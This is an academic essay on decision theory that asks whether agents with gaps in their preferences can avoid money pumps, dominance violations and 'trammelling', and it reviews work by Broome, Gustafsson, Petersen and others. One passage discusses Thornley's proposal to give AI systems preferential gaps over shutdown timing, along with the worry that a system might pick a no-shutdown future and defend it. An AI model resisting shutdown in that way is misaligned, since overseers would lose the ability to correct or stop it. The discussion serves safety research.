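In *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), John Broome argues against the simplest case for keeping to a plan, which is that intending to do something is itself a reason to do it. Suppose someone has no reason for or against an act and happens to decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, that person would now have a reason to do it and none against, so they ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could make this difference. He calls this the bootstrapping objection and credits it to Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

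The view that intentions are reasons is even less helpful when there are gaps in an agent's preferences. At node 4, the two-ends agent already has reasons on both sides, and a small extra reason for A would leave the gap open, just as a slight concern for steadfastness did. It would be surprising if an agent could create a reason strong enough to close the gap just by deciding.

Broome still thinks that intentions affect what rationality requires. In an interview with the magazine 3:AM, he says that rationality requires a person who intends an end to intend whatever they believe is a necessary means to it. He says it also requires people not to have contradictory intentions. His paper *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* illustrates the first requirement with a queen who intends to catch a plane at ten the next morning. If she believes that she must be awake at six, and that she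 will be awake then only if she intends to be, rationality requires her to intend to be awake at six. But the requirement is conditional, so she can also satisfy it by giving up her intention to catch the plane.

Requirements of this sort help the two-ends agent for most of the Precaution pump. While the agent intends to finish with A and believes that it must refuse the first three offers to do so, it can't consistently intend to accept any of them. The requirements don't help at node 4, where the agent can drop its intention to take A and form an intention to take B− without ever having inconsistent intentions. To show that the switch is irrational, one would need a separate requirement to keep an intention over time unless something counts against it. That requirement is close to the Conservative Approach, so it can't be assumed in an argument for that approach.

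### Judging a longer stretch of choices

Another possibility is that we should judge a series of choices as a whole rather than each moment separately. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is about people whose series of choices serves their large-scale, ongoing concerns badly, even though they remain answerable to those concerns. Her first case is incommensurable options. The two-ends agent fits her description if it swaps A for B and then B for A−, since it cares about its first end throughout.

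In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou shares Sergio Tenenbaum's complaint that theories of rational choice often ignore that actions take time. In Tenenbaum's example, from *Rational Powers in Action III*, someone listens to the radio before baking a cake. One more minute of listening never makes the difference between an acceptable cake and a bad one, but if they keep listening, they won't bake one at all. Tenenbaum denies that theory can pick out the exact moment they should have stopped.

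This challenges Rational Decomposition rather than Separability. If a course of action can fail without a mistake at any particular moment, Rational Decomposition is false, and Gustafsson's derivation of the precaution principle loses one of its four premises. He could reply, as he does about the self-torturer, that the listener's preferences are circular, since the listener may prefer each extra minute to stopping and yet prefer stopping early to listening all day. That reply doesn't work for the two-ends agent, whose preferences aren't circular. However, the radio example doesn't show that the agent's two swaps are irrational together, only how they could be if neither was irrational alone.

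Andreou (2020), in *Empowering Rationality*, argues that a person can sometimes choose between two options for a good reason whose force doesn't depend on how the options compare. At node 4, the fact that A completes an acceptable plan might be such a reason. It could justify taking A without making A better than B−, so the gap between them would remain. It would also explain why an agent might sensibly keep to its plan, but it wouldn't show that deviating is irrational.

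In *Incommensurable alternatives and rational choice*, however, Andreou argues that incommensurability is compatible with complete preferences. She also argues that reflecting on it suggests a person's preferences should be complete even over the incommensurable options they face, so she doesn't straightforwardly defend incomplete preferences.

### Which preferences set the standard?

Arguments from losses over time rely on some standard for when an agent has done badly. Johanna Thoma argues that they tend to switch between two such standards. Her *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018, published in a journal in 2020) is about risk, not gaps in preferences. She uses "separability" for the principle that what happens in one state of the world should not affect how an agent ranks the possibilities in another. This principle is related to the independence axiom and is different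 from Decision-Tree Separability.

Her main example is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, with a draw from 100 tickets.

| Choice | Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First | Risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second | Safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second | Riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

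Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Within each choice, the first 89 tickets pay the same whichever option people pick, so separability requires people to ignore those tickets. The other eleven tickets offer the same alternatives in both choices, so someone who takes the safe option in the first should take the safer one in the second.

Suppose an agent, Frieda, has the common preferences but chooses only after learning that the winning ticket is one of the last eleven. In both cases she then chooses between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of five million. If she takes the certain million each time, then in the second case she has followed the safer plan, which she would have rejected at the outset. She might pay in advance to bind herself to the riskier plan, and so take a sure loss.

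Thoma replies with a dilemma. If Frieda's ends include her attitudes to the gambles open to her when she acts, then taking the million serves her ends, and nobody has shown her to be irrational. If only her attitudes to final outcomes count, then the loss is a real failure, but she can avoid it without changing her preferences.

Gustafsson restates the two standards in terms of time. Under the first, an agent should bring about what it most prefers among the prospects open now, which supports backward induction. Under the second, it should do well by its preferences over the prospects open at the start, which supports judging its choices as a whole plan. According to Thoma, neither standard alone supports both backward induction and judging choices as a whole plan. Gustafsson asks why an agent can't accept both standards. He argues that an agent is irrational if its preferences force it to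 violate either one, and a money pump is meant to show that they do. The standards never conflict for an agent that maximises expected utility.

This reply depends on both standards being binding. A conflict between them might instead show that one is not, so anyone who argues that Frieda is irrational has to defend each separately. Even if Gustafsson is right about Frieda, his reply doesn't show that the two-ends agent is irrational. At node 4 the agent prefers neither A nor B− to the other, so it can choose either without taking something worse than what is still available. Only A also fits its preferences at the start, when B was available and was better than B−. By taking A, the agent meets both standards. Frieda can't do this in the second case, because she prefers one option at the start and the other when she has to choose.

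### Must deviation be irrational?

Decision-Tree Separability doesn't imply that an agent must ignore its history. At node 4 the agent has to choose between two options, neither of which is irrational, so it may as well take the one it planned on. Gustafsson agrees that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Separability only if it is a requirement of rationality. He also notes that it is unclear whether Rabinowicz thought violating the approach was irrational. Rabinowicz stressed that an agent can rationally expect to follow it.

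To avoid losses, an agent needs only to keep to its plan in fact, even if deviating would not be irrational. An agent that reliably keeps to acceptable plans, and knows this about itself, can refuse every trade in the Precaution pump and finish with A. Taking A− at node 1 would mean giving up a point for protection against its own later choices. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to penalise or remove one's alternatives may be a needlessly roundabout way of solving problems of cooperation and self-control. Giving up the point here would be even more wasteful, since the agent has no contrary preference to control.

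The habit alone doesn't refute Gustafsson's argument, because he applies the precaution principle even to an agent that is certain what it will choose later. Someone who relies on the habit and accepts Separability must still reject another premise behind the principle, and the best candidate is the Irrationality of Single Sourings.

Treating deviation from the plan as irrational would block the argument more directly, but it requires an explanation of how an option that no longer exists can constrain the agent's choice. Neither intentions nor consistency at a single time provides one. Relying on habit needs no such explanation and is the more defensible reply. However, an agent with the same gaps in its preferences and no such habit can drift from A to A− without ever choosing irrationally. One can call that agent careless or unlucky, but the agent that keeps A does so because of its habit,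 since its preferences would equally have let it take B−.

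## Do gaps conflict with dominance even in a single choice?

Every loss described so far takes at least two choices, so a defender of gaps can blame the agent's planning instead of its preferences. Other arguments against gaps involve only one choice, between two gambles. They rest on principles for comparing gambles. Each principle seems hard to deny, but an agent with gaps can't satisfy them all.

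### Opaque sweetening

The best-known case comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). An agent has no preference between A and B, and still has none if a small bonus is added to either. The agent chooses between two gambles on the same toss of a fair coin. The first gives A on heads and B on tails. The second gives B with the bonus on heads and A with the bonus on tails. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the agent chooses without knowing which item the bonus will come with.

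The case works equally well with sourings. Suppose the two-ends agent must choose between gambles G and H.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| G | A | B |
| H | B− | A− |

G is worth 5 and H is worth 4.5 at every weight, as in the coin version of the Dual-Souring pump. An agent that applies its weights to gambles therefore prefers G.

But suppose the agent considers each side of the coin separately. On heads, G gives A and H gives B−, and the agent has a gap between those. On tails, G gives B and H gives A−, and it has a gap between those too. However the coin lands, the agent won't prefer what G gives to what H gives, so it is puzzling that it should have to prefer G before the toss.

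These two ways of thinking correspond to two principles, which Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, state as follows.

- Stochastic Dominance: an agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to give something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to.
- Statewise Maximality: if an agent may have preferences on which no state gives it a preferred outcome from the first gamble, it may also not prefer the first gamble to the second.

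An example with money shows why Stochastic Dominance is attractive. Suppose one gamble on a fair coin pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more if the coin lands tails, but anyone who likes money should take the first, because its better prize is $4 instead of $3 and its worse prize is $2 instead of $1, with the same chance of each. It shouldn't matter which side of the coin pays which prize.

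G stochastically dominates H. G gives a one-half chance of something at least as preferred as A, while H gives no chance of this, and the same is true for B. Both gambles give a one-half chance of something at least as preferred as A−, and the same is true for B−. Stochastic Dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer G, while Statewise Maximality permits it not to.

The principles can't conflict if preferences are complete. With complete preferences, if G's outcome isn't preferred to H's in any state, then H's outcome is at least as good in every state, so G can't offer better chances. Someone sure of both principles could therefore conclude that gaps are irrational. Francis and Gustafsson instead assume for the sake of argument that gaps are permissible, and conclude that Statewise Maximality is false.

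### Judging gambles state by state

Bales and colleagues defend a version of Statewise Maximality about choices, which they call Competitiveness. An action is competitive if, in every state, its result is no worse than the result of any alternative, and they hold that a competitive action is always permissible. They apply this only where the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are. Without this restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that they will either die or survive, and so might as well skip the uncomfortable shelter, even though the shelter makes survival more likely.

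Their argument starts from ordinary dominance, the principle that an agent should choose an action if its result is at least as good in every state and better in some. They then consider a choice between two options. The first gives A in both state X and state Y. The second gives A− in state X and B in state Y. Ordinary dominance doesn't apply, because there is a gap between A and B, but they think the first option is plainly required. They explain this with a stronger principle, Strong Competitiveness, which requires a competitive action whenever some alternative isn't competitive. Strong Competitiveness builds on Competitiveness, which they consider simpler and even more compelling.

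The two-ends agent doesn't share their intuition. This choice has the same structure as the choice in the Single-Souring pump between keeping A and going on, so the agent has a gap between the two options unless X has a probability of at least 5/6.

Strong Competitiveness also leads to circular preferences. The following case, adapted from Francis and Gustafsson, has three equally likely states.

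| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | A− |
| Second | A− | A | B |
| Third | B | A− | A |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, the second is better than the third in state 2, and the third is better than the first in state 3. In each comparison, the agent has a gap between the two gambles' results in the other two states. When choosing between them in pairs, an agent that follows Strong Competitiveness must take the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, even though all three offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

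In *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, Doody (2019) considers such cycles a decisive reason to reject Strong Competitiveness. He adds that Strong Competitiveness doesn't entail Competitiveness.

The same objection weakens Gustafsson's more direct argument for keeping A in the Single-Souring pump, which is that going on risks getting A− with nothing to gain. That argument applies Strong Competitiveness to an uncertain event, the agent's own later choice. Someone who rejects the principle for coin flips needs a reason to keep it for future choices. Gustafsson's derivation of the precaution principle from four premises doesn't depend on Strong Competitiveness.

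Another defence of Statewise Maximality appeals to what the agent would prefer if it knew everything. The agent can be certain that once it learned how the coin landed, it would not prefer G's outcome to H's. So, the defence goes, it may lack a preference for G over H before the toss too. Francis and Gustafsson reply that agents shouldn't always defer to their informed selves. Suppose one gamble gives A on heads and A− on tails, and another gives A− on heads and A on tails. The agent should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though it would not be if it knew how the coin landed.

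An agent should not always defer to its informed attitude, even when that attitude determines what it may choose. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. They know that with full information they would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but if the terms are bad enough, they should still not bet. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that the argument lacks a reason for deferring to a lack of preference in particular.

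The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield gives a further defence. She argues that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to, and G can't lead to an outcome the agent prefers to what H would have given, so a theory that requires G demands more than the agent cares about. This argument has some force, but it treats a state as neutral whenever the agent prefers neither outcome. Francis and Gustafsson point out that if such states are neutral, the agent should prefer a gamble that is better than its rival in one state and in a gap with it in all the others, and this produces the same cycle.

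### Judging gambles by their chances

The concern for outcomes can support G instead. Francis and Gustafsson propose that a gamble can be favoured only in virtue of some respect in which its outcomes are preferable. For the two-ends agent, these respects are its two ends. On the first end, G scores ten more than H if the coin lands heads and nine less if tails. On the second, it scores nine less on heads and ten more on tails. G therefore averages half a point more than H on each end, so both ends favour it.

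This reply assumes that a gain on heads can offset a loss on tails, which a defender of Statewise Maximality may not grant. Francis and Gustafsson give a second argument that doesn't start from averages. Their gamble G* gives B on heads and A on tails. G* is better than H however the coin lands, since B is better than B− and A is better than A−. So if the agent is indifferent between G and G*, transitivity requires it to prefer G to H.

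To show that the agent should be indifferent, they use transitivity and two other premises. The Sure-Thing Principle requires an agent to ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome. The other premise applies only when one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about. In that case, the agent should not mind which outcome goes with heads and which with tails.

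Let C score (0, 0), so it is worse than A on one end, worse than B on the other, and no better than A or B on either end. There are again three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | A | C |

Each gamble comes from the one before by swapping C with either A or B. By the two premises, the agent is indifferent between each gamble and the next, so by transitivity it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These both give C in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. In the other two states, one gamble gives A in state 1 and B in state 2, and the other gives the reverse. The agent is indifferent between those, and so between G and G*.

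The argument doesn't require ranking A against B, so the two-ends agent can satisfy Stochastic Dominance in this case and keep its gaps. Someone who still wants to permit H could reject the Sure-Thing Principle, which people violate when they make Allais's pair of choices, but this would mean departing from expected utility theory in general. Rejecting the premise about easy comparisons is even less attractive, because an agent could then reasonably care whether a prize comes with heads or tails when the alternative is nothing. Stochastic Dominance is therefore the better supported of the two principles.

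### The dominance argument against incompleteness

A weaker principle than Statewise Maximality causes more trouble. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) call it Negative Dominance in *Share the Sugar* (also titled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*). Under this principle, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. Because the principle doesn't compare outcomes state by state, it allows G to be better than H as long as A is better than A−, which it is.

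Their argument is about which outcomes are better overall for a group of people. It applies to an agent whose preferences follow those judgements, such as a charity choosing between projects. The argument has four premises besides Negative Dominance.

- Personal Good: suppose each person is equally likely to exist under two lotteries. If one lottery gives everyone at least as good a chance of a life at least as good as any given life, and gives someone a better chance, it is better overall.
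- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and the two possible lives are incomparable for that person, the outcomes are incomparable overall.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, one person's life in it can get slightly better or slightly worse without making it comparable with either.
- Richness: the outcomes and lotteries in the argument are among those that can be compared.

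Let a and b be incomparable lives, such as an artist's and a banker's, and let a+ be a slightly better version of a. The outcome (a, b) gives the first person life a and the second person life b. Lottery 1 gives (a, b) on heads and (b, a) on tails. Lottery 2 gives (a+, a) on heads and (b, b) on tails.

1. By Incomparability Transmission, (a, a) and (b, b) are each incomparable with (a, b) and (b, a).
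2. By Small Improvements, the same is true of (a+, a), if a+ is a small enough improvement. (If only a worsening works, a similar proof applies.)
3. So neither outcome of Lottery 2 is at least as good as either outcome of Lottery 1, and by Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better.
4. Under Lottery 1, each person has an equal chance of a and b. Under Lottery 2, the second person has the same chances, and the first has an equal chance of a+ and b. By Personal Good, Lottery 2 is better.

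Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so if the premises are true, no two lives are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues extend the proof by replacing the two people with two groups, and single lives with ways of distributing lives within a group. The proof then also applies to incomparability that comes from a conflict between, say, total welfare and equality. If b stands for never existing, the proof applies to views on which adding a person can make a population incomparable with the original.

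### Which premise should a defender of gaps reject?

We can use a range of weights to show where the argument fails for an agent like ours. Suppose an agent scores each life on two ends and adds up the values of the two people's lives. Life a scores (10, 0), life a+ scores (11, 0), and life b scores (0, 10).

| Lottery | Weight | Value on heads | Value on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
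| 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 12 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 8 | 10.3 |

Lottery 2 is worth more on average than Lottery 1 at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so the agent prefers it, as Personal Good requires. But each outcome of Lottery 2 is worth more than 10 at one end of that range and less than 10 at the other, so neither is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, and the agent's preference violates Negative Dominance.

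An agent can violate this dominance principle in a choice that affects nobody else. The two-ends agent has a gap between the compromise D, which scores (4.9, 4.9), and each of A and B. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 however the two ends are weighted, while D is worth 4.9, so the agent prefers the toss to D even though it prefers neither A nor B to D.

Violating Negative Dominance need not be a mistake. Francis and Gustafsson imagine someone offered a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation. The alternative is an equal chance of $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain offer because it beats the gamble's average on both, even if they couldn't rank it against either of the other packages. Negative Dominance would forbid this preference because the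 principle depends only on how whole outcomes rank, not on the reasons behind those rankings.

Tarsney and colleagues defend Negative Dominance by arguing that if no outcome of one lottery is preferable to any outcome of another, nothing could require an agent to choose the first. The job offer is a plausible counterexample. But they also think that someone committed to incomparability would most naturally reject Negative Dominance, and they suggest replacing it with the principle that one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible completion, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ between completions. Lottery 2 passes this test in our example because its tails outcome is worth more than 10 at weights below 0.5, and its heads outcome is worth more than 10 at weights of 0.5 or above.

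An agent who gives this reply can no longer use Statewise Maximality, which is stronger than Negative Dominance and so must be rejected along with it. Tarsney and colleagues stress that several prominent defenders of incompleteness, including Schoenfield, Doody, and Bales and his co-authors, have made Statewise Maximality central to their theories of risk. The replacement is also a better fit for someone who thinks hard cases are indeterminate than for someone who agrees with Raz that neither option is better, however "better" is made precise.

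Rejecting Personal Good would also block the proof. Egalitarians already have a reason to reject it, because the principle can favour a lottery that is sure to leave people unequal over one that is sure to leave them equal. The philosopher Ralf Bader has said he would give it up. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that these doubts have no obvious connection with gaps. The remaining premises are harder to reject, because the proof needs only one pair of lotteries of the right kind.

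Personal Good and Negative Dominance also conflict in some infinite cases that contain no gaps. In one example, a lottery decides how many groups of possible people exist, and the groups have 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on members. In one version, the last group to exist has bad lives and everyone else has good ones. Bad lives then always outnumber good ones by one, but the probabilities are set so that anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life. In the other version, good and bad lives are reversed. The first version gives every person better chances, so Personal Good favours it. But if good and bad lives count equally and a higher total is better, every outcome of the second version is better than every outcome of the first. At least one of the two principles must therefore have exceptions, which makes it less clear that gaps cause the conflict in finite cases.

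Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that an agent with gaps can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and the independence axiom, given a rich enough set of options and some modest assumptions. He explores a theory that keeps the gaps and Negative Dominance but gives up independence. He proves that it is consistent, but leaves several questions about it open. The two-ends agent instead satisfies independence and violates Negative Dominance.

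An agent can therefore keep its gaps if it judges gambles by what they offer on each of its ends and not only by how their final outcomes rank. Someone more confident of Negative Dominance than of the job-offer example could still combine that principle with independence or Personal Good to argue against gaps. For anyone who finds the preference in that example reasonable, the arguments count only against certain rules for choosing under risk.

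## Does an agent that avoids all losses behave as if its preferences were complete?

A rule that protects an agent with gaps in its preferences from losses forbids some choices that those preferences alone would allow. The more the rule forbids, the more the agent may behave as if its preferences were complete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls this process trammelling. The concern is that, if it went far enough, the agent would avoid losses only by giving up its gaps in practice.

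### How a history narrows the range of weights

Suppose the two-ends agent gives up A for B in the Single-Souring pump. It has a preferential gap between B and A−, but Dynamic Strong Maximality now forbids it from choosing A− because it could have had A.

An agent with a fixed weight would keep B here if 10(1 − w) is at least 9w, which means that w is at most 10/19, or about 0.526. The two-ends agent therefore acts as if its range of weights had shrunk from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.526. It hasn't settled on a single weight, and the weights in the smaller range still disagree about A and B. (Giving up A for B would suggest a weight of at most 0.5 if it expressed a preference, but the agent was equally free to keep A.)

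A longer history can narrow the range. If the agent later swaps B back for A and then refuses to swap A for B−, this second refusal fits only weights of at least 9/19, or about 0.474, so the two refusals leave a range of 0.474 to 0.526. If the agent had instead refused the smaller sourings (9.9, 0) and (0, 9.9), both ends of the range would be within 0.003 of 0.5.

Even then, the agent would not behave exactly like one with a weight of 0.5. An agent with that weight would trade A for B+, which scores (0, 11), because B+ is worth 5.5 and A is worth 5. The two-ends agent may refuse the trade, since it has never had the chance of anything it prefers to A. The rule settles a choice between two unranked options only if the agent can get, or once could have got, something it prefers to one of them. The agent would behave as if its preferences were complete only once its history had settled every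 unranked pair in this way, which might take very long or never happen.

### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen and Eric Chen, who co-wrote this part of the essay, deny that trammelling occurs when the agent knows its decision tree. They use Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they make mandatory, and the choice the agent actually makes. In the Single-Souring pump, the agent's preferences permit it to aim for A or B at the start, but never A−. Refusing A− at the second node therefore doesn't remove any option that was permissible at the start.

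Petersen and Chen describe a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred that option all along. Petersen and Chen accept that an agent can reach a point where its path fits only one completion of its preferences, and that this completion then predicts the rest of its behaviour. They think this is harmless, because the agent is only carrying out a plan that it picked arbitrarily from several permissible ones.

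In a comment on the essay, John Wentworth replied that this only moves the trammelling to the first moment. He says the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans at the start, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Nobody can tell beforehand which preferences these will be, but he doesn't see why that should matter.

Wentworth was thinking of a proposal by Thornley to give AI systems preferential gaps between futures in which they shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown. If a system picked a future without a shutdown and then defended its plan, the initial gap would not have made it any safer. Petersen agreed that permissibility alone isn't enough for this purpose, and pointed out that Thornley's proposal also requires more of the agent.

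On the general point, Petersen answered that this isn't trammelling as the essay uses the word, because repeated choice doesn't shrink the set of permissible options. Picking a plan also isn't the same as picking a complete ranking. Suppose the two-ends agent chooses B from A−, A and B. It need not prefer B to A, because it might choose A if it faced the same options again. It also isn't indifferent between them, because it may still take A when B+ is also available.

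This is a good answer to the claim that the agent has complete preferences from the start. But it relies on what the agent would do if it faced a choice afresh, and Wentworth asked what the agent does after picking a plan. An agent goes through its decision tree once, and its actual choices may all fit one complete ranking even if its preferences would have allowed other choices.

### When results add up

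Another commenter asked Petersen for a decision tree in which complete preferences couldn't represent the agent's behaviour. In Petersen's example, the agent chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both items it chose. We can apply this to the two-ends agent by letting A+ score (11, 0) and adding up the scores.

| First choice | Second choice | Total scores | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 |
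|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | (21, 0) | 8.4 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| A | B | (10, 10) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B+ | A+ | (11, 11) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| B+ | B | (0, 21) | 12.6 | 10.5 | 8.4 |

The rule forbids only the second plan, which is worse than the third at every weight. Petersen points out that treating the gap between A and B+ as indifference would wrongly imply that the agent can't end up with B+ and B. That is correct, but other complete rankings allow this result. B+ and B together are the best of the four pairs at any weight below 10/21 (about 0.476), A and A+ are best at any weight above 11/21 (about 0.524), and B+ and A+ are best in between. An observer can therefore find a fixed weight that explains whichever permissible plan the agent follows. The commenter similarly concluded that if a complete agent could have produced the same behaviour, one might as well build the complete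 agent.

If the agent goes through the tree twice, no fixed weight would lead it to (21, 0) once and (0, 21) the other time. But if it foresees both rounds and their scores add up, the rule forbids this combination, because the total is (21, 21) and the agent could have had (22, 22) by choosing B+ and A+ both times. An agent that gives up eleven points on the second end for ten on the first, and elsewhere does the reverse, loses a point on each end. To avoid such losses, it has to trade one end for the other at a roughly constant rate.

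The compromise D, which scores (4.9, 4.9), shows the same effect. The two-ends agent may take D in a single choice between A, B and D. But if it foresees a long series of such choices and the scores add up, it may take D at most once, because taking A once and B once gives (10, 10), while taking D twice gives only (9.8, 9.8).

Wentworth suggested, in a discussion with Thornley, that small decision trees leave out most opportunities to trade, and that the counterexamples they provide would matter much less in a larger world. Petersen replied that the results about avoiding losses hold for trees of any size. They do, but avoiding losses in a large tree can require the agent to act almost as if it had a single weight. Wentworth's description is therefore close to the truth where many foreseen outcomes add up, although the agent's preferences let it start with any of several weights. The description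 fits less well where outcomes don't add up, as in Raz's choice between two careers.

(*Why Not Subagents?* makes the separate argument that an agent with gaps would deliberately bind itself to more complete preferences.)

### Choices the agent did not foresee

Petersen and Chen's reply depends on what was permissible at the start, so it doesn't cover options the agent had never thought of. Petersen considers an agent that takes some result to be final, assigns no probability to anything coming after it, and then discovers another choice there. Decision theorists call this awareness growth. Under ordinary uncertainty, by contrast, the agent assigns a probability to each possible continuation and can plan for all of them.

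If the new choices lead only to results the agent already knew about, there is no trammelling. Suppose the agent can see A, A− and B, takes B, and then finds it can swap B for A or A−. It may still finish with A or B, and A− is no more acceptable than before. Petersen proves that this holds generally when there are no chance events. The proof relies on the principle that an option acceptable in a large set is also acceptable in any smaller set that contains it.

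Discovering new outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent sees only A and B, takes B, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. It couldn't have ruled out A− at the start because it hadn't thought of it. But the agent has already turned down A, so swapping would leave it worse off than if it had taken A. To avoid this, it must keep B even though it has a preferential gap between B and A−.

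Petersen extends the rule to handle such cases, so that the agent treats the newly discovered branch as if it had been in the original tree. The agent ignores anything it might have discovered on branches it can no longer reach.

This extension requires transitive preferences. The teacher in Richard Bradley's example leaves Ann and Carol unranked but prefers Ann to Bob and ranks Bob equal with Carol. If only Ann and Carol seem eligible for the prize, the teacher may choose Carol. If the teacher then learns that Bob is also eligible but it is too late to choose Ann, neither remaining student is acceptable. A teacher with complete and transitive preferences would have ranked Ann above Carol and avoided this problem.

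Petersen proves that if the agent's preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent stays free to choose between its available options whenever they are all unranked against each other and it prefers no other result to any of them. The last condition covers every result the agent has preferences about, including those it hasn't yet discovered.

Petersen then derives the minimum number of such options by sorting results into comparability classes. Two results are in the same class exactly when the agent can compare them. The five options in the original table form two classes, one containing A, A− and A−− and the other containing B and B−. No matter how the agent discovers these options, it will remain free to choose between A and B whenever both are available, because each is the best in its class. In general, the agent stays free to choose between at least as many options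 as there are classes.

Petersen describes this as an upper bound on trammelling, but it still allows a great deal of it. If each of two classes contained a thousand results, the theorem would guarantee the agent a free choice only between the best result in each. The agent's history could still determine its choices between the others, and those may be most of the choices it faces.

The theorem also assumes that comparability is transitive, so that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. This is a stronger assumption than transitive preferences, and the two-ends agent violates it once we add (6, 0) to the table. The agent prefers both A and B to (6, 0), but it can't compare A with B. The assumption is better suited to results that differ in kind. In Petersen's illustration, each result has two labels, and the agent can compare two results only if their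 first labels match, in which case it prefers the one with the higher second label.

Chance events cause a similar problem. A lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B has average scores of (9, 1). The two-ends agent prefers both this lottery and A to A−−, but it can't compare the lottery with A. So even lotteries over the original five options no longer fall neatly into classes. Petersen left chance events under awareness growth for later work but suspected that they wouldn't change the main conclusions. Petersen may be right about the agent's freedom to choose between some options, but the proof based on classes doesn't apply directly to chance events.

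### Telling a gap from a hidden ranking

The argument about trammelling partly depends on whether "preferences" means the attitudes that guide an agent or the ranking that an observer infers from its choices. Wentworth eventually asked whether trammelling would complete the preferences that the agent's choices reveal, even if its original preferences still had gaps.

Economists face the same problem with status quo maintenance, people's tendency to keep what they have instead of trading it. Someone might keep A when they own A, and keep B when they own B. Mandler (2004) writes in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* that behavioural economists usually explain this by letting preferences change with what people own, which in effect treats one person with different possessions as several agents. Mandler objects that this makes many properties of preferences untestable and leaves no way to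 judge whether a decision makes the person better or worse off.

Alternatively, the person's preferences may stay the same but be incomplete. The person neither prefers one of A and B to the other nor is indifferent between them, and so keeps whichever they own. Their choices then reflect this habit as well as their preferences, and an observer who treats every choice as a preference will mistake the habit for a change in preferences.

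The two-ends agent's refusal of A− has the same two explanations. Either its range of weights shrank when it gave up A, or the range stayed the same and the agent follows a rule that takes account of what it gave up. The first explanation also makes it harder to say why the agent needed the rule. If its preferences change whenever it trades, there may be no single standard by which ending up with A− instead of A is a loss.

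To decide between the explanations, an observer would need to see how the agent chooses from several fresh starts, in which it doesn't treat the choices as parts of one plan. The observer would also need to know what the agent believes. As Petersen points out, a choice between lotteries depends on both beliefs and preferences, so it can't reveal either without assumptions about the other. When the options are certain and the agent understands them, these observations would help:

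| Choice | Agent with a hidden fixed weight | Agent with a lasting gap |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, repeatedly | Always chooses the same one, unless w = 0.5 | May choose either |
| A or B+, after choosing both ways between A and B | Always chooses B+ | May choose either |
| A− or B, with and without an earlier chance of A | Makes the same choice in both cases, unless the options tie | May take A− only if it never had the chance of A |
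| A, B or D | Never chooses D | May choose D |

The first two choices don't rule out an agent that draws a new weight at random each time. The third choice can, because such an agent would be just as likely to take A− whether or not it had ever had the chance of A. Choosing D would be even stronger evidence of a gap, since D isn't best at any weight. But an agent with a gap might never choose D, for example because it follows Levi's rule.

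The order of the options can also help distinguish incomparability from indifference. *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu 2019) studies a decision-maker who goes through a list, compares each new candidate with the current choice, and keeps the current one if the two are incomparable. If the two-ends agent follows this procedure, it ends up with A when A comes first and with B when B comes first. An indifferent agent that never trades without a reason would do the same. But if B comes first and A+ second, the indifferent agent switches to A+, while the two-ends agent keeps B. Mu works out which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and how far an observer can recover the underlying preferences from them.

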